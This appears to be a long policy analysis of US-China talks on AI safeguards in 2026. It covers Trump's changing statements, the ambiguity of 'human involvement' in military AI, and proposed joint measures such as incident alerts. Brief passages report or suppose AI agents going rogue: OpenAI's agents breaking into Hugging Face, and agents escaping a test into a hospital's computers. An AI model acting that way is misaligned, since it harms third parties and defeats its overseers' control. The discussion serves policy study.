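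None of the reports of Trump's three appearances has him mentioning weapons, soldiers or military decisions in connection with AI. When the NBC interviewer asked him to define the minimum, he did not say that a human has to approve any attack, though that would have been a short and popular answer. This omission is odd if the two leaders had settled the point as clearly as Bessent suggested, but Trump might have forgotten it or might think of military AI as a separate subject from guardrails.

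### What Bessent's words cover

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, "any military decisions" would include routine choices such as which trucks to repair, which radio frequencies to use and which satellite images an analyst should look at first. Software already helps with many of these. The phrase would also cover defensive weapons that have to act faster than people can. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Phalanx is decades old and isn't "super intelligence", but a modern AI system doing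 the same job would need the same speed. It is hard to believe that Trump gave up such systems in a conversation and that nobody at the Pentagon objected.

"Major military actions" is more plausible but leaves much more out. Bessent did not say what makes an action major, which matters most where the two countries' navies and air forces operate close together. If an autonomous Chinese patrol boat destroyed an American drone in the South China Sea, for example, nobody would call that a major military action. A rule limited to major actions would therefore not cover it, even though it could lead to a major action.

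A ban on *launching* an operation without a human is narrower still. If a general orders an air campaign in the morning and AI then picks every target until the evening, with no one reviewing them, a human has still launched the campaign.

#### Who decides when a human is "involved"

Even for a single strike, "involved" doesn't specify who makes the decision. An AI system might search drone footage for enemy command posts, mark a farmhouse and recommend a strike. An officer sees the recommendation on a screen with a confidence score, has ten seconds before the next recommendation arrives, and presses "approve".

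The strike passes Bessent's test because a human was involved. It was also not autonomous in the usual sense, because the missile would not have launched without the officer. But the officer did not find the farmhouse, could not check who was inside and had no time to ask. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, particularly if the machine has been right before. If the officer approves every recommendation for a month, the approvals show little more than that someone was there.

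A small change in the design of the system would alter the officer's role without clearly breaking the rule:

| What the officer does | Is a human "involved"? | Does a human decide on this strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the evidence and chooses the target | Yes | Yes |
| Approves the AI's choice in ten seconds | Yes | In form, though perhaps not in substance |
| Can cancel within ten seconds, or else the system fires | Arguably | Only by stopping it |
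| Sets the search area that morning and then leaves | Arguably | No |

Military writers use "human in the loop" when a person must approve each strike and "human on the loop" when a person can only intervene. Bessent used neither term. American policy has also avoided choosing between them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. The understanding would go well beyond that directive if Bessent meant that a person must approve every strike that AI proposes, but the United States could comply without changing anything if he meant only that a person must play some part.

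China's phrase, "human control", sounds stricter, because someone can take part in a process without controlling it. It is also much broader, since it covers all AI and not only weapons. But it is no clearer about who must do what. A government could say that the farmhouse strike was under human control because the officer could have refused, or that it wasn't, because the officer had no basis for refusing. An understanding based on both phrases would therefore rest on two vague tests. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had yet explained how the understanding would work.

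### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Both governments reported an earlier US-China statement about humans and military AI, made when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, also around an APEC summit. According to the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same point. The leaders also called for care in developing military AI more generally, but in much looser language.

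The nuclear sentence was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. It probably required neither side to give anything up, since the United States already had a policy of keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions and Xi is unlikely to delegate his. But its subject was clear, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, very few people can order its use, and "control over the decision" identifies what the human has to keep. Both governments also published the point, so neither could later deny having made it.

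Bessent's claim covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, requires less human involvement and comes from only one government. If it is accurate, Trump and Xi extended a principle about nuclear weapons to conventional war, where armies make thousands of decisions and both countries are building autonomous systems. That would be a bigger step than the one in Lima, and one would expect more evidence of it.

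The three-way declaration of 19 November makes the missing text more noticeable. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but doesn't mention human control of nuclear weapons, though a sentence on this would have fitted easily and Xi had already accepted one. Russia may have objected, or nobody may have proposed it.

### What the two governments have published since

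The White House published a fact sheet on Xi's September visit but does not seem to have published one on the Shenzhen meeting. It did publish the three-way declaration and a release about Trump's Fox interview.

Timing may explain some of this. A Reuters story on AsiaOne reports that officials said before the trip not to expect announcements on the two countries' tariff reductions, and that the presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The White House may be saving its list for that meeting, but if AI is on the list, any agreement on it is still unfinished.

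China's foreign ministry does not appear to have answered Bessent in public, though its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had chances to raise the subject. When a reporter asked about the three-way summit, he replied that China had already released information on it (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). Three days later, in answer to a question about tariffs, he urged both countries to deliver on "the important common understandings between the two presidents" but did not list them (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026*, 2026). The phrase would fit almost anything that Trump and Xi have discussed since May, so it does not establish that they agreed on anything about military AI.

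China's silence is not reliable evidence of consent, even though a false claim about its president and armed forces would seem to call for a correction. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the name "super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had accepted. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that they had, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) ("Foreign ministry spokesperson answers a question on artificial intelligence"). It replied that China respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus, which suggests that they had not yet reached one. Chinese officials evidently preferred to avoid the question politely rather than contradict Trump, and they may be just as reluctant to contradict Bessent.

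### An understanding or two parallel statements

One piece of evidence for an understanding is Bessent's specific, on-the-record claim about a meeting he was in a position to know about. The claim also fits Xi's known view that AI must always remain under human control, which would cover AI that chooses targets. Xi accepted a version of this principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump would have had little reason to refuse, since a loose promise to keep humans involved would cost American companies nothing. China's same-day accounts have also sometimes left out things Xi agreed to, as the readout of 24 September shows.

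However, Bessent is the only source for the military point. Chinese officials left it out of their readout, although they had a good reason to include it. It would have flattered Xi by applying his own principle to the most dangerous use of AI. Trump also left it out when an interviewer asked him what the guardrails were. Bessent's wording shifted between "any" decisions and "major" operations within one interview, which is more likely if he was summarizing a conversation from memory than if he was reading out negotiated terms.

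These objections are strong against an oral understanding with terms, but weaker against the idea that the two men only said similar things to each other. Most likely, Xi repeated his line about human control, Trump said he agreed, one of them perhaps mentioned weapons, and Bessent then reported the exchange in its most concrete form. This is a guess, but it explains all three versions without assuming anyone lied. If it is right, the military point was a shared opinion, and the broader talk of working together on AI safety was an agreement in principle. Neither would oblige the American or Chinese armed forces to change how they use AI.

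## How the November statements compare with his earlier ones

Trump had spoken favourably about AI safeguards with Xi once before, in May 2026, but had turned against the idea by late September. His remarks after the Shenzhen meeting therefore look more like a return to his May position than a new one. He gave lukewarm approval to safeguards in general for most of the year, apart from about two weeks in September when he rejected them almost completely.

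### April to July

On 15 April, Fox Business broadcast an interview that Maria Bartiromo had taped with Trump the day before. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company would not make it generally available, and Bartiromo asked whether it threatened the banking system. Trump thought the problem could be worked out, but said "we have to be careful with it". She later asked, one after the other, whether government should have some safeguards and whether there should be a "kill switch" for some AI agents. According to the transcript that Senate Democrats published, he answered, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI."

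Trump's answer in this interview was "There should be". Chiacu and Heavey (2026) quoted only those words in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, and treated the safeguards and the kill switch as one thing. Shivaram (2026) reported in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* that he said "there should be regulations on AI", but neither he nor Bartiromo mentioned regulations in that exchange, and Shivaram was probably merging the question with the answer. The answer fits the kill switch slightly better, since only the question about it began "Should there be". If that is what he meant, he backed something more specific in April than anything he is known to have named in November. But it was a three-word answer to a double question, and he changed the subject straight away.

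A month later Trump visited Beijing. During the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides were going to discuss "the AI guardrails", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg report, quotes what Trump told reporters on Air Force One on 15 May, after the talks. He said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The governments signed nothing on AI, as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* pointed out, and officials spoke only of a possible series of talks.

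Trump's closest earlier match to "at least on a minimal basis" came on 2 July, when Joe Kernen of CNBC asked him in the Oval Office whether Chinese AI was catching up and whether any new restrictions on technology would make sense. "Well, you need some guard rails," Trump said, "but you want to do as little as possible." The question was muddled, so he may have been thinking partly of export restrictions. But "as little as possible" can only express a wish to keep safeguards small, which supports reading "minimal" in November as an upper limit.

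He then told Kernen how he thought a guardrail should work, according to the transcript from Senate Democrats. When officials see "a bad player", he said, "we stop the player quickly and effectively", and he said they had done so recently. He probably meant Anthropic, though he did not name the case. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June the administration blocked the release of two of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over "national security concerns", and restored access several weeks later. OpenAI also restricted a new model at the administration's request.

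At the end of July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026).

### The rejections of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development, and other industry leaders agreed with him. The next day, at the Irish Open golf tournament at Trump's resort in Doonbeg, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before complaining about people who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

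News organizations interpreted that sentence differently. The Associated Press presented it as playing down the need for checks, while NPR's headline for *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) added that he "is not against some guardrails". Both readings are defensible, because he accepted guardrails in passing but spent the rest of the answer arguing that the people asking for them were wrong. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he thought the greater danger was coming second.

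Trump removed the ambiguity a day later, on 14 September, when he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to the Associated Press. This was his bluntest rejection of rules all year, but the thinking was close to what he told Kernen in July. Both times, the safeguard was a president who steps in when he sees a problem, and companies would not have to follow any standing rule.

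An NBC report that Trump had rejected guardrails and called concerns about AI a hoax most likely dates from 14 September or the day after. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) is a version of the same Associated Press story, and ABC last updated it at 2:16 a.m. Washington time on 15 September. The remark was public by 29 September, when Reuters referred to it. The NBC report is easy to confuse with Trump's NBC interview of 19 November, in which he took nearly the opposite position.

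On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would feature heavily in their talks but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also" (reproduced by Political Wire). Xi described China's position differently at the White House that day, saying that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The two statements could be compatible if Trump meant only that neither side wanted new restrictions that week, but his post would not have led readers to expect Xi's speech.

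Trump's clearest statement against working with Xi came on 29 September, when he said that governing AI jointly would hurt American companies. He was speaking to an audience that included technology executives at the Washington launch of America.gov, a government website that uses AI. He said the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way". According to KSL, he added that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways", so he may have been objecting to joint rules rather than to talks.

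### The *60 Minutes* interview

CBS broadcast Trump's next major statement on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, in a *60 Minutes* interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. That evening CBS News published *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), which covers the programme, and *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump* (2026), which covers the longer conversation. The AI remarks reached most readers on 9 November through Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), and the quotations here follow its wording.

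Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, adding, "I don't mind guardrails." He worried that regulations could drop the country into "a deep second position" because, he said, China did not restrict its own companies in this way. Reuters noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

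People say "I don't mind" about things they will tolerate. The phrase is more favorable than his September posts but less favorable than what he told NBC eleven days later.

He was also wrong about China. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules target political content much more than hacking or loss of control, so Trump could fairly say they would not do much to slow a dangerous model. But they are binding, and American federal law has no close equivalent.

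Within eight weeks, Trump said that China wanted to leave AI alone, that China had no restrictions, and that Xi wanted guardrails. Each description suited the argument he was making at the time, so what he said in November is weak evidence of Xi's views. In this case, though, the Chinese readout supports him.

### What changed and what did not

| Date | Safeguards in general | Safeguards with Xi | Lead over China |
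|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | "There should be" | Not discussed | "Leading China by a lot" |
| 15 May | "Standard guardrails" | "Possibly working together" | Not in the reported remark |
| 2 July | "As little as possible" | Not discussed | "Substantially number one" |
| 13 September | "We can put guardrails" | Not in the reported remarks | "Whoever wins AI wins" |
| 14 September | A strong president is enough | Not in the reported remarks | Not in the reported remarks |
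| 24 September | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | No change wanted | Not in the post |
| 29 September | Not in the reported remarks | Against | "I want to keep it that way" |
| 8 November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Not in the reported remarks | No "deep second position" |
| 19 November | In favour, at least minimally | In favour | Nothing that stifles AI (APEC speech) |

The third column shows the clearest change. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, and seven weeks later he said they would work together on rules. This reversed his September position, but differed from what he said in May only in dropping the word "possibly".

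The *60 Minutes* interview falls between the two dates but does not show Trump changing his mind about Xi; his attitude to safeguards at home softened first. In his reported answers, he treated China as the competitor that American safeguards might help and did not mention it as a partner in writing them.

Trump's concern with the American lead did not change. It appears in most of these statements, including the favourable ones, and in April he endorsed safeguards and turned to the American lead in the same sentence. This concern can support either working with Xi or refusing to. If China has no restrictions, as Trump told Douthat, then American safeguards are a handicap, and persuading Xi to accept the same ones would remove it. In September he argued instead that rules shared with China would take away American companies' advantage. He has not explained publicly why he now finds the first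 argument more persuasive.

He also never listed the measures he had in mind, though reporters asked him directly at least twice, on 15 May and 19 November. In May he answered as though everyone already knew what the guardrails were. In November he was more candid, saying that he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

### The criticism of "standard guardrails"

The May remark drew an immediate objection. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* said "there are no standard guardrails." American rules were a patchwork of state laws, with California the furthest ahead, and the federal government had done little. The federal standards agency's framework for managing AI risks was voluntary. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan made 90 recommendations, which Gizmodo thought amounted to very little. China had published more detailed frameworks, covering risks to jobs and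 misuse in weapons, but Gizmodo described those as optional too.

Gizmodo did not mention China's binding rules on public AI services, but they strengthen its argument, because they have so little in common with American law that they could hardly be a standard for both countries. The Next Web made the narrower point, which is harder to dispute, that the two governments had not said on the record what the guardrails would cover.

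"Standard" can mean "usual", so Trump may have meant the subjects his officials routinely raised, such as hacking with models like Mythos. Those would be topics of discussion, not guardrails. Before the trip, US officials had told reporters that they would bring up AI and explore a regular channel for discussing it. Leading AI companies also share some practices, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Trump did not say that he meant these.

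Even hacking would have been an awkward subject for a shared rule. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that both countries were testing how well frontier models could attack computer systems, possibly for use against each other. Trump did not seem scandalized by hacking between the two countries. When Bartiromo asked him in April about a major cyberattack that the FBI had attributed to China, he said, "They do it to us, we do it to them, you know?"

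Gizmodo's objection does not apply to the November statements in its original form. "Standard" implies that a list of rules already exists, so critics could look for the list and report that there wasn't one. "Reasonable" and "minimal" express approval of rules that have yet to be written, without implying that a list exists.

The Next Web's objection applies even more strongly to the November statements. In May the two leaders had only just raised the subject, so it would have been surprising if they had agreed on terms. By November their officials had held a session of the AI dialogue and Trump had met Xi twice more, yet he still could not name a measure. He could have pointed to the dialogue and the planned incident channel, neither of which existed in May, but the reports of his November appearances don't show him doing so.

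### Why his position moved

The simplest explanation is that Trump changed his mind about the danger. Some of his administration's actions support this. The administration issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) read these as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period of leaving companies fairly free to do as they chose. The order asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

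The timing of his statements counts against this explanation. If Trump had become steadily more worried, his statements should have become more favourable, but the harshest ones came three months after the order. He also told Douthat in November that the risks were manageable, much as he had told Bartiromo in April that the trouble with Mythos could be worked out. His willingness to say the word "guardrails" seems to have changed more than his estimate of the danger.

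AI incidents explain Trump's statements earlier in the year better than his later ones. Bartiromo's questions in April were about Mythos, and Shivaram linked the administration's new interest in safety to Anthropic's warning about the model. The talk of further controls in July followed directly from the attack on Hugging Face. That effect had faded by September, when Amodei cited the same attack as a reason to slow down and Trump answered with the "conspiracy" post. Reuters did not tie his November change of tone to any new incident.

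Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden, told NPR in May that she thought the administration was looking ahead to the midterms. Polls showed Americans growing more sceptical of AI, and she thought the administration wanted voters to see it responding. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good.

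Yet Trump did the opposite of what this theory predicts. He was most dismissive in the last weeks of the campaign, when speaking well of AI safety might have won votes, and became open to safeguards only after his party had lost both the House and the Senate. A different electoral explanation fits better. Democrats would soon control Congress and could send him AI bills, so he had a practical reason to start sounding willing to negotiate. His offer to work with them on *60 Minutes* supports this, as does his later remark about not vetoing reasonable safeguards, but it is still an inference from timing. When Douthat asked him to explain the defeat, Trump began by saying that he had not been on the ballot. And a deal with Democrats would not require one with Xi, so the election explains his tone on domestic rules better than his remarks about China.

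Advisers may have had more influence on Trump's position on China. Bessent announced in Beijing that the two sides would discuss guardrails a day before Trump talked about them, and he has led the American side of the dialogue since. Axios described a month of back-and-forth inside the White House in the spring over how to regulate the release of new models, and Shivaram found that some officials still opposed regulation because they feared it would slow innovation and alienate technology leaders. If Trump heard from both camps, he might well have repeated whichever he heard last. But Bessent's influence was clearly limited, since he was pursuing talks with China throughout September, including in the week when Trump said he did not want to work with Xi. None of these reports describes an adviser changing Trump's mind.

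What Trump said about joint safeguards depended more on his audience than on anything else. He spoke well of them in May and November, both times around a summit in China at which he wanted to show that he and Xi got on. He spoke against them at home in September, in front of American technology executives who would have had to follow the rules. His two most sweeping rejections, on 14 and 24 September, were social media posts, written with no interviewer to push him. When interviewers asked whether he could accept *some* guardrails, as Bartiromo and Kernen did in effect, he usually gave the easy answer and said yes.

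This evidence is circumstantial too, and nine statements are not many. The September remarks were also made close together, so a bad mood lasting two weeks might explain all of them. A better test would be what Trump says about working with Xi the next time he speaks to American AI executives.

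## Which joint measures could fit the description

Trump has not named a measure, but his officials and outside experts have proposed several. The most common proposals are that the two countries compare how they test AI models, warn each other about AI incidents, and work together against criminals or terrorists who use AI. The weaker versions of all three would not limit what a company may build, so they could count as "minimal".

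| Measure | What a government would reveal | How the other could check | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety practice | How it tests models and, indirectly, what they can do | Try the methods on its own models | Yes |
| Warning about incidents | A failure, and perhaps the weakness behind it | Compare a warning with its own records, though it can't detect a missing one | Yes, if voluntary |
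| Acting against criminals and terrorists | Which attacks it can detect, and how | Watch whether attacks and arrests change | Yes for sharing information, no for restricting open models |

### Exchanging safety practice

Before Shenzhen, the administration came closest to listing safeguards in Bessent's New York speech on 10 November. Besides human oversight and the incident channel, the list included plans to "exchange best practices" for testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The list may have been mainly American, since EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue omitted testing and human oversight.

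The fullest version of the idea is in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly, starting with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. For each, they would compare how they test a model before release and what they do about the problems they find. Neither side would promise to adopt anything. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because each country acts when it thinks a step is sensible and not in return for a concession.

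Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the experts discuss how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would keep some information secret, including the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist biology knowledge developers have fed into a model. He also wants American officials to ask the AI companies beforehand what is safe to share.

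The experts may find it hard to stay within those limits. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include questions about biological weapons, and the results show how capable the model is. If the experts say only that they hired virologists and gave them two weeks, they reveal little but don't help the other side much either.

Each country could check the other's methods by trying them at home. American testers could also test most leading Chinese models themselves, because these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and compare the results with what Chinese officials had told them. Chinese testers could not do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Neither country could examine the other's unreleased models, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

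*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposes a more ambitious version. It asks both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and on controlling models. It argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, which is doubtful because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. It argues more convincingly that American publication could help even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might use the research in open-weight models that people run worldwide.

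Trump could accept an exchange of testing practices even if he meant "minimal" as an upper limit, since it would cost American companies almost nothing. But comparing tests prevents no harm unless someone changes what they do as a result, so it might not count as a safeguard.

### Warning each other about incidents

The September announcements did not define an incident. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, had suggested a definition after the Beijing summit in May, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, and endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that one government blames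 on the other.

Their channel would be voluntary, and civilians would run it. On the American side, the State Department could take the lead with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese hospital's computers, which is plausible after July's attack on Hugging Face. American officials would use the channel to explain what the agents were doing, when they started and how to block them, and to say that nobody had ordered the attack. They would not have to hand over the model, but they would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its agents, and they might have to describe a software flaw before anyone had fixed it.

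Chinese engineers could compare this account with the hospital's records. They would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had ordered the attack, because a government could send the same message to disguise a deliberate one. They could also learn little from silence, which might mean that there had been no incidents, that American officials had decided not to report one, or that the company had never told the officials. Karson and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped.

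A working hotline helps only if someone answers it. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and AI agents could do a great deal of damage in that time. Karson and Koh therefore want officials to use the new channel routinely between emergencies. They prefer civilian hosts partly because Beijing has cut off military contacts in political disputes, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

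The drawback of a civilian channel is that some of the most dangerous incidents would be military. A 2024 article in Lawfare described a hypothetical case in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell China's that the system's behaviour was unintended. The crisis-communication memorandum that the two militaries planned in September might cover such a case.

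A more basic gap is that the two governments have no agreed criteria for a warning. Without them, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. Agreeing on those criteria would probably do more good than the line.

This measure fits Trump's words best of the three, because the two governments had already agreed to it. As Bessent described it, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each government can send the other a warning but doesn't have to. A duty to report within, say, 24 hours would be a bigger step, since each country would probably have to make its companies report incidents to the government first.

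### Acting against criminals and terrorists

When Trump visited Beijing in May, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to ensure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Non-state actors are groups that don't work for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organizations. Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session of the AI dialogue was not held until September. Before that session, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to the Center for American Progress, which quoted the story, American officials had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. The wording of that proposal is close to that of the accord Trump signed with American AI leaders later that month.

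If a Chinese company noticed a gang using its model to attack banks, it could send American companies the gang's network addresses and samples of its malicious code so that they could block the gang too. Sharing this information would reveal something about how the Chinese company detects attackers. For biological weapons, companies could compare how they spot users seeking help with dangerous pathogens. Singer points out that some of the best protections have little to do with AI, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, and that every country would need them.

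People who disagree about much else accept that the two countries share this interest. McGuire, a critic of Beijing, says that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both. The Chinese commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Fudan University, 2026) says that both have a national security interest in preventing terrorists and criminals from carrying out AI-enabled attacks. It also observes that Bessent's focus on non-state actors turned attention from military rivalry to a threat that both governments could comfortably discuss.

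If non-state actors must not "get a hold of" powerful models, as Bessent put it, Chinese companies would have to stop releasing them as open-weight downloads. Beijing would not see such a ban as moderate. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against asking for one, because China would see it as a backdoor way of holding back its AI industry. The United States does not restrict its own open models, and Trump's AI Action Plan encourages them.

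State hacking is another obstacle. Axios reported that Anthropic had accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and that the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos. Neither government would want to help the other's companies identify AI-assisted hackers if some of those hackers worked for it. American officials could see whether criminal attacks from China became rarer, but they could not easily tell whether Chinese officials had protected a gang they found useful.

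### Why stronger limits are hard to verify

McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an agreement that meaningfully constrained Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify". During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs, but an AI model is a file that a company can copy in secret. Satellite images can show a data centre and help estimate how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

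Researchers have proposed checking compliance through on-site inspections and monitoring devices built into chips. Both would give a rival some access to the country's most valuable facilities. A cap on the very largest training runs is probably not impossible to verify, because those runs need so many chips that they are hard to hide. It would be closer to impossible to verify a promise about how carefully a company tests a model it never releases.

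The three modest measures mostly avoid this problem, because each country would gain something even if the other cheated. American experts who learned a better test from their Chinese counterparts, for example, would still have it if China stopped using it. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They think Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but that each country would have kept to it anyway.

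McGuire also thinks the nuclear statement was sensible, but he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one". He does not believe either country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. If he is right, the human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen must be loose enough that neither side gives up much military advantage.

The largest proposals would need much more verification. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", or deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. Anthropic has endorsed coordinated pacing if it is lawful, verifiable and effective, conditions that are hard to meet when so little can be verified. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

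The Center for American Progress reports that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would make checking easier because both sides would see the results. It would also require American companies to let Chinese officials examine their models, or at least watch while someone else did. Trump seems unlikely to call such a requirement minimal.

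### Whether Beijing would take the talks seriously

The American experts draw different conclusions from the same disappointing meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Biden administration sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, which better planning could fix.

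Singer agrees that the two sides came to Geneva expecting different conversations, but he thinks China has changed since then. His main example is Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

This is good evidence that Chinese researchers take the dangers seriously, but McGuire's argument is about the Chinese government. Karson and Koh have more direct evidence about the government. China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. But a government can worry about losing control of AI and still care more about catching up, so McGuire could accept this evidence without changing his mind.

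Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, suggested to Axios that one way to judge China's intentions was whether it sent technical experts. The dialogue's September session is not encouraging by that standard, because it took place within the trade talks and the commerce ministry's announcement, as Global Times reported it, did not mention technical experts. But some may have attended, and the United States had put its own Treasury secretary in charge.

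Hart also complained that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials favour talks because Washington can likewise use them to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Both governments therefore have a reason to attend even if they distrust each other, but also to say as little as possible.

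#### Chips as a test of sincerity

The Fudan commentary partly supports McGuire's claim that Beijing will always link AI safety to chips. It was written by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, who don't speak for the government, but it calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

They also think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of American chip sales in place of fair access to the market. Under US rules issued in January, sellers of certain chips must pay the American government a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen fit this view. He told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy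 under licence, according to AsiaOne. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips.

McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject trading chips for safety promises. The administration seems to agree. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it left chip controls out of the incident-alert proposal it made in September. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which is their best answer to the Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is really about competition.

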